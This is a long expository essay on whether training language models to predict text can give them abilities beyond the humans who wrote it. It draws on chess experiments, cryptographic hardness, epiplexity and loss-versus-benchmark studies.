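Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), commented under Yudkowsky's essay that the training objective also leaves open how a model does its most useful thinking. The model might work out an answer by its own methods and then use it to predict what a human would say. Or it could reach the answer by predicting what a human would say, having learned to copy the steps people take when they reason. Those steps would lead to correct answers for the same reason they do when people use them.

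Christiano proposed a way to test whether a model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The model first predicts how a news story will turn out, and then predicts what a person would say while thinking through the same question step by step. If the simulated person's forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each approach had advantages, because models have absorbed a great deal about news stories that people don't know, but people's reasoning steps are very useful. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a model that predicted perfectly would be far more intelligent than humans. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that limit, so he considered the question empirical.

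Current models are much better at hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which gives some support to the second possibility. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to correct answers, including steps that no person would have written. A model that starts by copying human reasoning may therefore move away from it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a further objection in 2025. A perfect predictor of web text gives each continuation the probability it has on the web, whether or not the continuation is true. Suppose a model had somehow learned how to solve the alignment problem, and a user typed "The solution to alignment is:". People on the web often say that nobody has solved the problem, so the correct prediction is something like "a challenging problem", and giving the solution would be a prediction error. Presenting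 the text as part of a textbook written in 2050 doesn't help much, because on today's internet a passage that opens like that most likely comes from a discussion of how to prompt language models, or from an eccentric forum.

Millidge argued that learning more facts improves a model's predictions at first, but that later improvement comes from reproducing people's mistakes more exactly. A model might even generalize beyond its data for a while and then lose this ability as its predictions improve. Millidge compared this to children who say "goed" until they learn that the past tense of "go" is irregular.

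Yudkowsky and Millidge disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky is mostly talking about what a predictor must be able to work out and Millidge about what it will write. To predict Brahe's records perfectly, a model has to compute how Mars moves, and in this case the most likely text is also the true one. But the same model might answer an open question about planets as an astronomer of 1600 would. Maia-2 does this on a small scale when it encodes the threat and still predicts the blunder. Millidge allows that models may already contain discoveries that are hard to get out. Instruction training doesn't remove this difficulty, because the model then predicts what a helpful assistant would say, and that assistant doesn't know about those discoveries either. Reinforcement learning can push a model further, as long as there is a way to judge which answers are better.

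### Models trained on weaker players

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal, asked how well a future GPT would play chess if it had learned from every human game but no computer games. Titotal thought it would learn to play like the best humans but lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that this depends on the order in which the text presents events. If a text presents each event after its causes, a model predicting the next event doesn't need to do better than the process that produced it. But many texts give the outcome first. If every game in the training data began by naming the winner, a good enough model could play at a superhuman level after the words "This is a game which white wins". One weakness of this suggestion is that White can also win because Black plays badly.

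Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran a more modest version of titotal's experiment. They trained three networks to predict the text of online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player at 1450 should score about 93% against one at 1000, so the 1000 network was much stronger than the players it learned from. The 1500 network did not surpass its players.

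The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the network chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the network draws moves in proportion to its probabilities, and close to 0 it nearly always plays the most likely move. Suppose 30% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 70% are split evenly among seven different mistakes. A network that predicts these players perfectly finds the best move 30% of the time at temperature 1, and nearly always at a temperature near 0. The low temperature works like a vote, in which the best move wins because the mistakes are split. If 60% of the players make the same mistake, the network nearly always makes it too at a low temperature.

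Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, a network that exactly reproduces the players' average behavior cannot outperform the best of them unless its temperature is lowered. This agrees with Millidge's point that perfect prediction by itself reproduces what people do. The researchers think the third network failed because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves less for voting to correct. They also wrote that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts, because the model only removes errors.

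A second chess experiment bears on Sutskever's imaginary wise person. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a network that matched 54.1% of the moves of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, in games held back from training. The network's own rating was 1886, far below Nakamura's. Further training on one player's games at a time improved the match for 13 of 14 players, by at most 3.2 percentage points, and changed the network's rating by no more than 40 points. A decent amateur would probably choose many of the same moves as a strong player, so a model can predict more than half of the strong player's moves without finding the ones that win games. The network had only thousands of games from each player to learn from, and a larger network might do better. Still, this network matched more than half of Nakamura's moves without playing nearly as well as he does, which makes it harder to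 believe that predicting an imaginary wise person would make a model think like one.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides voting that a model can outdo its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a made-up world. In the voting test, each of 100 experts had 20% of the facts right, but their errors differed, and the model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. In the second test, experts shared misconceptions but wrote more often about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts.

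The third test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, and the model had to say where the company's founder was born. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, which factoring or working out the orbit of Mars would require.

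The best-known cases of AI surpassing its human teachers come from games, but they don't settle whether prediction alone is enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned from human games and then from playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed the top players in three days. Both learned from a clear signal of who won, which predicting text doesn't provide.

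AI has also begun to produce new mathematics. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* mentions the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI succeeded by applying an idea from a different subfield, much as the answer in the third test of Abreu and colleagues came from combining what separate experts knew. A system that starts from human text can therefore do what the people who wrote the text had not done. It is hard to say how much of this comes from prediction, because the systems that do new mathematics have also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

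## Do the factoring and hash examples prove too much?

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also leads to a plainly false conclusion. Suppose someone argues that predicting the end of a mystery novel well requires working out who did it, and that training rewards good prediction. They conclude that training will produce a model that can work out who did it. The same reasoning applies to a list of hashes followed by their plaintexts. Predicting the list well requires inverting the hash function, so training should produce a model that inverts hash functions. Language models have been trained on many hashes next to their plaintexts, and this hasn't happened. A model may give the common password that a hash belongs to, but only because the pair appears on many web pages.

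So predicting a text well can require an ability that training never produces. The network must also be able to carry out the computation, the computation must be learnable from the available text, and the ability must lower the loss enough to justify the weights it uses.

Hashes fail the first of these conditions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a network performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations to predict a token. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so a model that has just read the hash of one of them couldn't spend even one operation on each candidate before predicting the first letter. An ordinary program could try them all, because it isn't limited to a single forward pass. If the plaintext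 is long and random, no computer could try all the candidates.

An ability can also be easy to carry out but hard to learn. Suppose a string of bits is labeled "odd" or "even" according to how many of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. Anyone who knows the positions can easily compute the label. But Ran Raz proved in 2018, as Finzi and colleagues recount, that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length needs exponentially many random examples to discover the positions. Neural networks have a further difficulty because training improves them gradually. A model learning arithmetic can lower its loss by getting the rough size of a sum right before it can add exactly. A good hash function allows no such partial progress, since a nearly correct method of inverting it predicts no better than guessing.

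Sutskever's conditional claim holds despite this objection. If a model did predict unfamiliar plaintexts from their hashes, it would have found a way to invert the function. But this doesn't imply that training will produce such a model.

### The discussion under Yudkowsky's essay

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised versions of this objection within a day. Kulveit agreed that the difficulty of next-token prediction has no upper limit, but said we can infer very little from this about what a GPT will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, and we can infer almost nothing about them from the fact that the task is impossible. Kulveit argued that humans and GPTs both face a problem of "cognitive economy" because they have limited computation and must use it where it reduces their prediction error most.

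This affects Yudkowsky's example of the actress who predicts another person's mistakes without being prone to them. Kulveit argued that the most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the same process that caused it. Predicting a random mistake, or the made-up word "mongo", would take so much data and computation that a predictor with limited resources would hardly attempt it. If Kulveit is right, such a predictor will often work much like the imitator that Yudkowsky says a GPT is not.

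Christiano made a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But anyone who picks moves at random wins a third of the time. If a trained player also wins a third of the time, the difficulty of perfect play isn't an interesting fact about that player. Christiano thought the difficulty of a GPT's task was similarly uninformative, because GPTs were nowhere near perfect prediction. He guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss was much easier than matching people at what people do.

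In this game, a predictor that ignores the encrypted message gives each of the three moves a probability of 1/3 and has a loss of 1.58 bits per round. Because the message determines the move, a model could in principle reduce this loss to zero. If its loss stays at 1.58 bits, it has learned nothing from the message despite the possible gain.

Training even discourages confident guesses when they are no better than chance. Suppose the plaintext of a hash is a string of random letters. A model that gives each letter a probability of 1/26 has a loss of 4.7 bits per letter. If it instead puts 90% on one letter and is right once in 26 times, its average loss is about 7.7 bits. The model does better by predicting the base rates, meaning the overall frequencies of the letters.

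Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the internet must contain pages explaining RSA with worked examples, so a perfect predictor would have to factor the numbers on them. The commenter saw no reason to think real networks could ever predict that well, and said Yudkowsky needed to show that they plausibly could. Someone replied that a system can be dangerous without being able to reverse hashes.

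Yudkowsky answered that the essay denied only that human ability is a ceiling for models trained on human text. But a later reviewer complained that Yudkowsky had argued for a modest claim and then asserted a stronger one in the title and last line, and suggested "Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No." as a better title. A defender said the essay was about whether training still rewards improvement once a model reaches human level, not the lowest loss a particular network can reach.

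The modest claim survives the objection because denying a ceiling doesn't imply that a model will gain any particular ability. But Yudkowsky also says that GPTs probably won't think as humans do, because they have a harder problem to solve. That inference assumes that they solve it, and with hashes they don't. The hash example is also weak as an argument against a ceiling, because training rewards superhuman prediction but no bounded predictor can earn that reward. Yudkowsky needs his other examples, such as the medical report and the positions of Mars, to show that a real model could gain by surpassing people, since better prediction is at least feasible in those cases.

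### Text that only looks random

A predictor with unlimited computation can be completely certain of a product's factors, while to a bounded one they are close to random. Cryptographers define this difference exactly. They count a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time method A almost always fails to reverse it:

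P(A finds an input that f turns into f(x)) < negl(n)

Here x is a random string of n bits, and negl(n) is a negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The method succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as x. Multiplying two long primes is the best-known candidate.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In October 2026 Mazor and colleagues still described the existence of one-way functions as an open conjecture that most of modern cryptography relies on. The definition of a one-way function describes how hard inversion becomes as inputs grow longer, so it doesn't strictly apply to SHA-256, whose output has a fixed length. People who call SHA-256 one-way mean that no one knows a feasible way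 to invert it.

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a fast function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random string with more than a negligible advantage. JAX, a widely used machine learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when no polynomial-time predictor reading its output from left to right can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. Pseudorandom text is therefore about as hard to predict as text can be for a next-token predictor with bounded computation.

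Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited computation could try every seed, identify the right one after reading a few hundred bits, and predict the rest with certainty. Its total loss would be at most 256 bits. A bounded predictor would lose about 1 bit on every bit of the string, or about a million bits in total.

### How much a bounded predictor can learn

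Finzi and colleagues turned this difference into a measure of what there is to learn from data. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program P, they add its own length in bits, written |P|, to its expected loss on the data X. The best program, P*, is the one with the lowest total:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

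In the lowest total, the remaining loss, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is called the time-bounded entropy, and the length of the program, |P*|, is called the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Adding 1,000 bits to the program lowers the total only if it cuts the loss by more than 1,000 bits, so epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor with that time limit can usefully extract.

A string that alternates 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, since the best program gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator behaves like the coin flips when computation is limited to polynomial time. Its time-bounded entropy is almost as high as its length allows, and its epiplexity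 is almost constant, however long the output. The program that produced the string is short and fast, but knowing it doesn't help predict the string without the seed.

By this measure, a bounded model can learn almost nothing from a good hash. It can learn that a SHA-256 hash has 64 characters and which characters can appear, and then its loss stops falling. Inverting the function would lower the loss enormously, but no program can do it within the time limit. The best program therefore doesn't invert the function, which is why the objection fails for hashes.

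Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their rough method measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, and small if the loss never falls or if it falls at once and then stays flat. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to steer a second network through training. The rough estimates are typically several times higher, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

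They tried this on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and its two neighbors' old values. There are only 256 rules. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule. Rule 15 produces a repetitive pattern, and the loss fell quickly to its minimum. With rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same time to run, so a generator's simplicity doesn't determine how much a model can learn from its output.

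An ordinary program could compute the final row of rule 30 exactly with 3,072 single-cell updates, which is trivial for a computer. The networks failed because they had to give the answer without writing out the rows in between, and perhaps because they couldn't learn the computation through training. Real models may therefore fail on problems that are far too easy to count as hard in cryptography. Finzi and colleagues think smaller differences in computing power, such as the difference between a fixed number of steps and a variable one, probably also matter in machine learning, even if they matter less in cryptography.

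### The order of the text

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that networks predict two primes followed by their product much better than the same numbers in reverse. Finzi and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let f be a one-way function that gives every input a different output of the same length, and let x be n random bits. If x comes first, a predictor's loss is n bits on x and zero on f(x). If f(x) comes first, a polynomial-time predictor's loss is about n bits on f(x), which looks random, plus an extra loss on x that grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. With unlimited computation, the total loss is n bits in either order.

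They also tested the effect with eight steps of rule 30, which many researchers believe is one-way. Networks that predicted the later row from the earlier one reached the entropy floor, but those that had to recover the earlier row from the later one stayed above it at every row length tested.

Finzi and colleagues also took chess games from Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward. Predicting the moves from the board is harder, because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position. The two orders gave similar results with little computation, but with more, the networks that read the board first had both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity.

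The researchers then trained both kinds of network on new tasks. The two were about equally accurate at chess puzzles, but the board-first networks were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So the harder order produced worse predictions but more useful knowledge. Unlike with hashes, a network can partly work out the missing moves, and each improvement lowers its loss. Yudkowsky's point about text that is harder to predict than to write seems most relevant to real training when, as here, prediction is hard but a model can still make progress.

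### Inferring what the writer already knew

Finzi and colleagues connect their theory to Sutskever's murder mystery, which they date to 2019. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the story around that choice, but a predictor has to infer who did it. To study this difference, they generated data with a simple process, hid part of the starting information, and trained networks to predict the result.

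In the harder version, the process ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells. The network received the starting row with some cells missing and had to predict the final row. If h random cells are missing, no predictor can average less than h bits of loss on the final row. The networks reached this minimum, but the computation they needed for training grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of running every possible starting row through the rule and discarding those that don't match the final-row cells revealed so far. Three missing cells leave 8 possible starting rows, and ten leave 1,024. The process that generated the data had the whole starting row, so it had only one row to run.

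The easier version used a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows each of the others. The process drew a sequence of 512 symbols from the table, and the network received the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. Estimated epiplexity was higher than when the network received the whole table or none of it. The network had therefore learned a method of estimation that the generating process never used.

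A mystery novel resembles the easier version because it may have only half a dozen suspects, while a hash of a long random text could come from an astronomical number of plaintexts. Comparing each suspect with the clues is a short search, though judging whether a clue fits may take considerable knowledge about people. No reader inverts hashes, but attentive readers sometimes name the culprit, so at least some bounded predictors can do the task. The objection therefore gives little reason to think that mysteries are computationally out of reach. It does mean that someone has to show separately that training produces the ability in a network that can't take extra steps to reason before giving the name.

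### Structure that an unlimited predictor would not need

Limits on computation can also force a model to learn more. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. These rules produce stable blocks, patterns that blink, and gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computation doesn't need to recognize gliders, because it can apply the rules to every cell as many times as necessary. A predictor with limited computation may not be able to run all the steps, but it can still predict fairly well if it recognizes gliders and has learned how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A program that does this is longer than the rules themselves.

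Finzi and colleagues also use the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Like AlphaGo Zero, it started from the rules alone. A computer with unlimited computation could play chess perfectly from just the rules by examining every possible continuation. AlphaZero could not do this, and during training its network acquired megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

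Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect with rule 54, which also produces gliders. They trained one type of network to predict the final row directly. Another type, which they call looped, produced the intermediate rows first, much as a language model can write out its reasoning. At first, with more computation, the direct network predicted better and its estimated epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computation, the looped network suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity of the best solution dropped sharply. The looped network had probably learned the rule itself and applied it step by step, so it no longer needed a large stock of facts about gliders. The researchers inferred this from their measurements, and they did not prove that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

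They expect such a drop to be rare with natural data. In principle, a computer could predict a novel by simulating the physics of the author's brain, but a real predictor will never have that much computation. It has to use something more like gliders, and for human behavior the obvious candidates are motives, beliefs and habits. This is a good argument for Sutskever's view, and it depends on models having limited computation, since a predictor with unlimited computation wouldn't need such concepts.

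The argument doesn't show that a network's shortcuts will be the concepts people use. Learning many facts about how detective novels usually end would also help a bounded predictor, and it would add to epiplexity just as a grasp of motives would. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues estimated that, for a fixed budget of computation, web text contains more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games more than small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was random, and even in web text, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

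### A perfect compressor that cannot predict

Prediction and compression are closely related, and Mazor and colleagues proved two theorems about when they can be treated as the same thing. The first is that efficient predictors and compressors are interchangeable, to within 2 bits, as long as the codes keep texts in alphabetical order.

Such a compressor can be turned into a predictor. Feeding random bits into the decompressor would produce texts with short codes often and texts with long codes rarely, which gives every text a probability. Predicting the next token requires the total probability of all texts that begin a certain way. Because the codes are in alphabetical order, these texts occupy one continuous block, and a quick search finds both ends of it. If the texts that begin "the murderer was" occupy a thousandth of all the codes, and those that continue with "Anna" occupy a four-thousandth,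 the probability of "Anna" is 1/4.

By the second theorem, whether the alphabetical order is necessary depends on whether one-way functions exist. If they do, some texts have a perfect, fast compressor but no good efficient predictor. Mazor and colleagues construct such a text by writing the output of a pseudorandom generator and then its seed, the same arrangement as a hash followed by its plaintext. Suppose that the seed has 256 bits and the output 512. The compressor keeps only the seed, and the decompressor recovers the output by running the generator again. The compressed text is therefore 256 bits long, exactly the entropy floor. An efficient predictor has to predict the output first, cannot distinguish it from random bits, and so incurs a loss of close to 512 bits on the output alone. Strictly, the theorem gives a bound for increasingly long seeds, where the predictor's excess loss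 is at least nearly as large as the length of the seed.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test that distinguishes pseudorandom strings from random ones. If an efficient predictor had a noticeably lower loss on pseudorandom strings, it would give many of them much more than an equal share of the probability. It can't do the same for most random strings of that length, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Anyone could then identify pseudorandom strings by checking the probability that the predictor gives them, but by definition no efficient test can do this.

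Mazor and colleagues also proved the reverse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then any efficient compressor yields an efficient predictor that is almost as good, whatever the order of its codes. So the alphabetical order matters only because some functions are hard to invert.

This result weakens the claim that compression is a sign of intelligence. The compressor in the example is perfect, but it only deletes the part of the text that it can regenerate. It can do this because it has access to the whole text from the start. A compressor for mystery novels could likewise use the last page to compress the rest. A next-token predictor has to predict the last page from the earlier chapters alone, and Sutskever's example depends on this restriction.

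### Wrong answers and new methods

A model that can't compute an answer may still produce one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, where "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. The correct message looks no more likely to the model than a great many wrong ones, so any message it names will almost certainly be wrong. It can reliably avoid an error only by answering "I don't know."

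Pretraining doesn't necessarily teach a model to decline to answer. When a web page has an encrypted message and a heading for its solution, a solution usually follows, so a bounded model predicts best by spreading probability over plausible messages. Sampling from that distribution produces a fluent answer that is almost certainly false. The model may still have predicted as well as any bounded predictor could, so its mistake isn't evidence that it failed to learn something training could have taught it.

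These limits don't guarantee that factoring and hash functions are safe from AI. They apply to a predictor that has to output the next token after a fixed amount of computation, whereas an AI system that does research can reason at length, run programs and check its results. If such a system found a fast way to factor large numbers, that would show that multiplying primes was never a one-way function. But the system would have found the method by doing mathematics, so the discovery wouldn't be evidence that training on lists of products and their factors had taught it to factor.

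## How much does training reward naming the culprit?

Training rewards a model for correctly guessing the culprit's name only as much as the guess lowers its loss, which is very little. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 3 bits per token, for a total of 300,000 bits. Just before the detective names the culprit, a model that gives each of eight suspects a probability of 1/8 will lose 3 bits on the name, while a model that has solved the case will lose almost nothing. Solving the case therefore saves about 3 bits out of 300,000, or 0.001%, and lowers the average loss from 3 bits to about 2.99997.

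A model could reduce its total loss just as much by predicting punctuation slightly better. If the novel has 6,000 commas, lowering the loss on each by 0.0005 bits also saves 3 bits. A 3-bit loss on the name is only average for a token in this book.

The percentage understates the name's share of the loss that training can reduce, since much of the 300,000 bits is entropy that no model can remove. If the floor were 2.5 bits per token, a model could save at most 50,000 bits, and the name would still account for only 0.006% of them.

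### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen gives rough figures, in bits per character, for each stage of a model's learning. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings this down to about 5, vocabulary and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes longer.

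Models next learn skills that readers notice but that lower the loss very little. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that can't match pronouns to names has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to the loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, and Branwen puts it at under 0.02. Describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead is a worse mistake, but Branwen estimates that such mistakes add less than 0.0001 bits per character. The culprit's name affects the loss even less. At four characters per token, the novel in the illustration has 400,000 characters, and 3 bits spread over all of them is 0.0000075 bits per character.

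Branwen estimated that people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that models were still more than 0.4 bits short of this. Branwen thinks closing this gap is what takes intelligence, and sums up the idea as "The last bits are deepest." Branwen compares these last bits to rare decisions in life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, so people differ mostly in rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. Improving those choices can matter a great deal, even if the average improvement is small.

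A tiny fall in loss might therefore reflect a large gain in understanding. But if most of what we call intelligence helps only with the last small reductions in loss, a model can get close to the lowest possible loss without it.

### How much ability does a lower loss buy?

Writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist made an objection of this kind. The essay divides the case for expecting general intelligence from larger language models into four steps:

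1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computing power and data, without any new ideas.
2. The loss might keep falling all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. It would be able to write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, for example, or every part in a debate between leading economists.
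4. Models become smarter fast enough, as their loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

The first three steps grant nearly everything Sutskever's argument says about a perfect predictor, and nost accepted them. The dispute was over step 4. Someone will pay for a noticeable gain in intelligence if it takes ten times as much computation, but nobody will if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. In the worst case, the important abilities all come with a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need enormous test sets to distinguish it from random variation. Branwen's claim about the last bits makes this worry more serious, because the more understanding those bits require, the longer a model can improve at prediction without becoming much smarter.

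Branwen's evidence for step 4 was that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2 after the loss had, by Branwen's account, halved. The halving seems to come from mixing units. GPT-2's loss of 3.3 is in bits, but GPT-3's loss of 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms and is equal to about 2.5 bits, so the loss fell by roughly a quarter. In their essay, nost questioned whether GPT-3 was much smarter at all. On most tasks in OpenAI's own tests, it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either the tests missed most of what GPT-3 could do, or its size added very little.

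The essay also points out that raising the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2% reduces the penalty by one bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 0.03 bits. A growing model therefore gains most by fixing its worst failures, and becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. Based on this and on reading thousands of samples, nost predicted that larger models would be very useful but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. GPT-3 had written a plot summary in which the wizard Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital, and nost expected GPT-4 to make such mistakes too, but less often. The draft appeared in November 2021 with a note that nost no longer fully endorsed every claim. Another note mentioned early results in which models suddenly improved at some tasks once they had about 100 billion weights.

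The forecast was wrong about what AI systems would be able to do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. OpenAI's loss on its own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss fell by less than a quarter between the first ChatGPT and systems that do new mathematics, so those abilities evidently did not require the last small reduction in loss.

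It is harder to say how much of this came from better prediction. Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but later training can change its abilities while its pretraining loss stays the same. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

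The timing also suggests that later training made a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on another index of ability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss showed no such change that year. Cotra and Denain found that it fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026. GPT-4's MMLU score is better evidence against the forecast because GPT-4 came out before the 2024 change, though it too had training beyond pretraining.

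### Compression and test scores

Comparing many models answers the question in step 4 more directly. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 openly available models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they also measured the models' loss in bits per character on matching text, such as GitHub code for the coding benchmarks. They chose recent text so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

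In each area, the correlation between loss and average score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean all the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. With the three areas combined, it was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points. The models differed in their makers, designs, training data and tokens, so the pattern isn't just the progress of one model during training.

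A straight line means that a given fall in loss raised the score by the same amount whether the loss was high or low, so within this range later bits mattered no more and no less than earlier ones. A follow-up on code models, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), found a logarithmic relationship instead. On such a curve, lowering the loss from 0.4 to 0.2 bits per character raises the score as much as lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4, so each bit saved raises the score more as the loss falls. This is closer to what Branwen expected, at least for programming.

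The correlation depends on measuring loss on text that matches the test. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on ordinary web pages. They also left three models from Alibaba's Qwen series out of the mathematics comparison because they had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. A correlation also can't show that better prediction caused the better scores, since more computation and better data could improve both.

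For mystery novels, the most important limit of Huang and colleagues' measurements is the length of text. They let each model see at most 1,900 tokens at a time, about 2% of the novel in the illustration, so being able to connect the last page with a clue in chapter 3 would not have improved a model's results.

### A reward spread through the book

A model that tracks motives, alibis and who knows what can use this knowledge throughout the novel, though the arithmetic so far has counted only its help with a single word, the culprit's name. If the doctor left for London in chapter 3, someone else must answer the door in chapter 4. If the niece hasn't heard about the new will, she won't mention it at dinner. Suppose tracking such facts saves half a bit on one token in 50. Over the whole novel that comes to 1,000 bits, more than 300 times the saving on the culprit's name. The same knowledge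 also helps to predict romances, court reports and office emails, so a model doesn't have to learn it from detective stories.

The number of books matters because, by the measure Finzi and colleagues use, a skill is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it takes up. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 mysteries that a reader could solve. A skill that helped only with the culprits' names would save 30,000 bits in total, so it would have to fit into less than 4 kilobytes. A skill that saved 1,000 bits per novel could take up more than a megabyte. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but judging by these numbers, a general ability to keep track of people is much more likely to develop than a special ability to solve murders.

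This reply has a limit, because tracking what characters say and do is easier than working out what the author is hiding. Knowing the hidden fact improves prediction very little anywhere in the book. If an edition printed the culprit's name before chapter 1, predicting which of the eight suspects it named would add 3 bits of loss. By the chain rule, an ideal predictor has the same expected total loss whether the name comes before the chapters or after them, so knowing the culprit from the start can reduce its loss on all the chapters combined by at most 3 bits on average. However many clues the author plants, together they provide at most 3 bits of information about which suspect did it.

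So training gives a large reward for learning about motives and alibis, but still only a small one for drawing the final conclusion from them. A model that already tracks all these facts, though, may need little else to draw it. A defender of Sutskever's argument could say that training rewards most of the detective's work for other reasons, so the 3 bits per book only have to be enough for the model to learn the last step.

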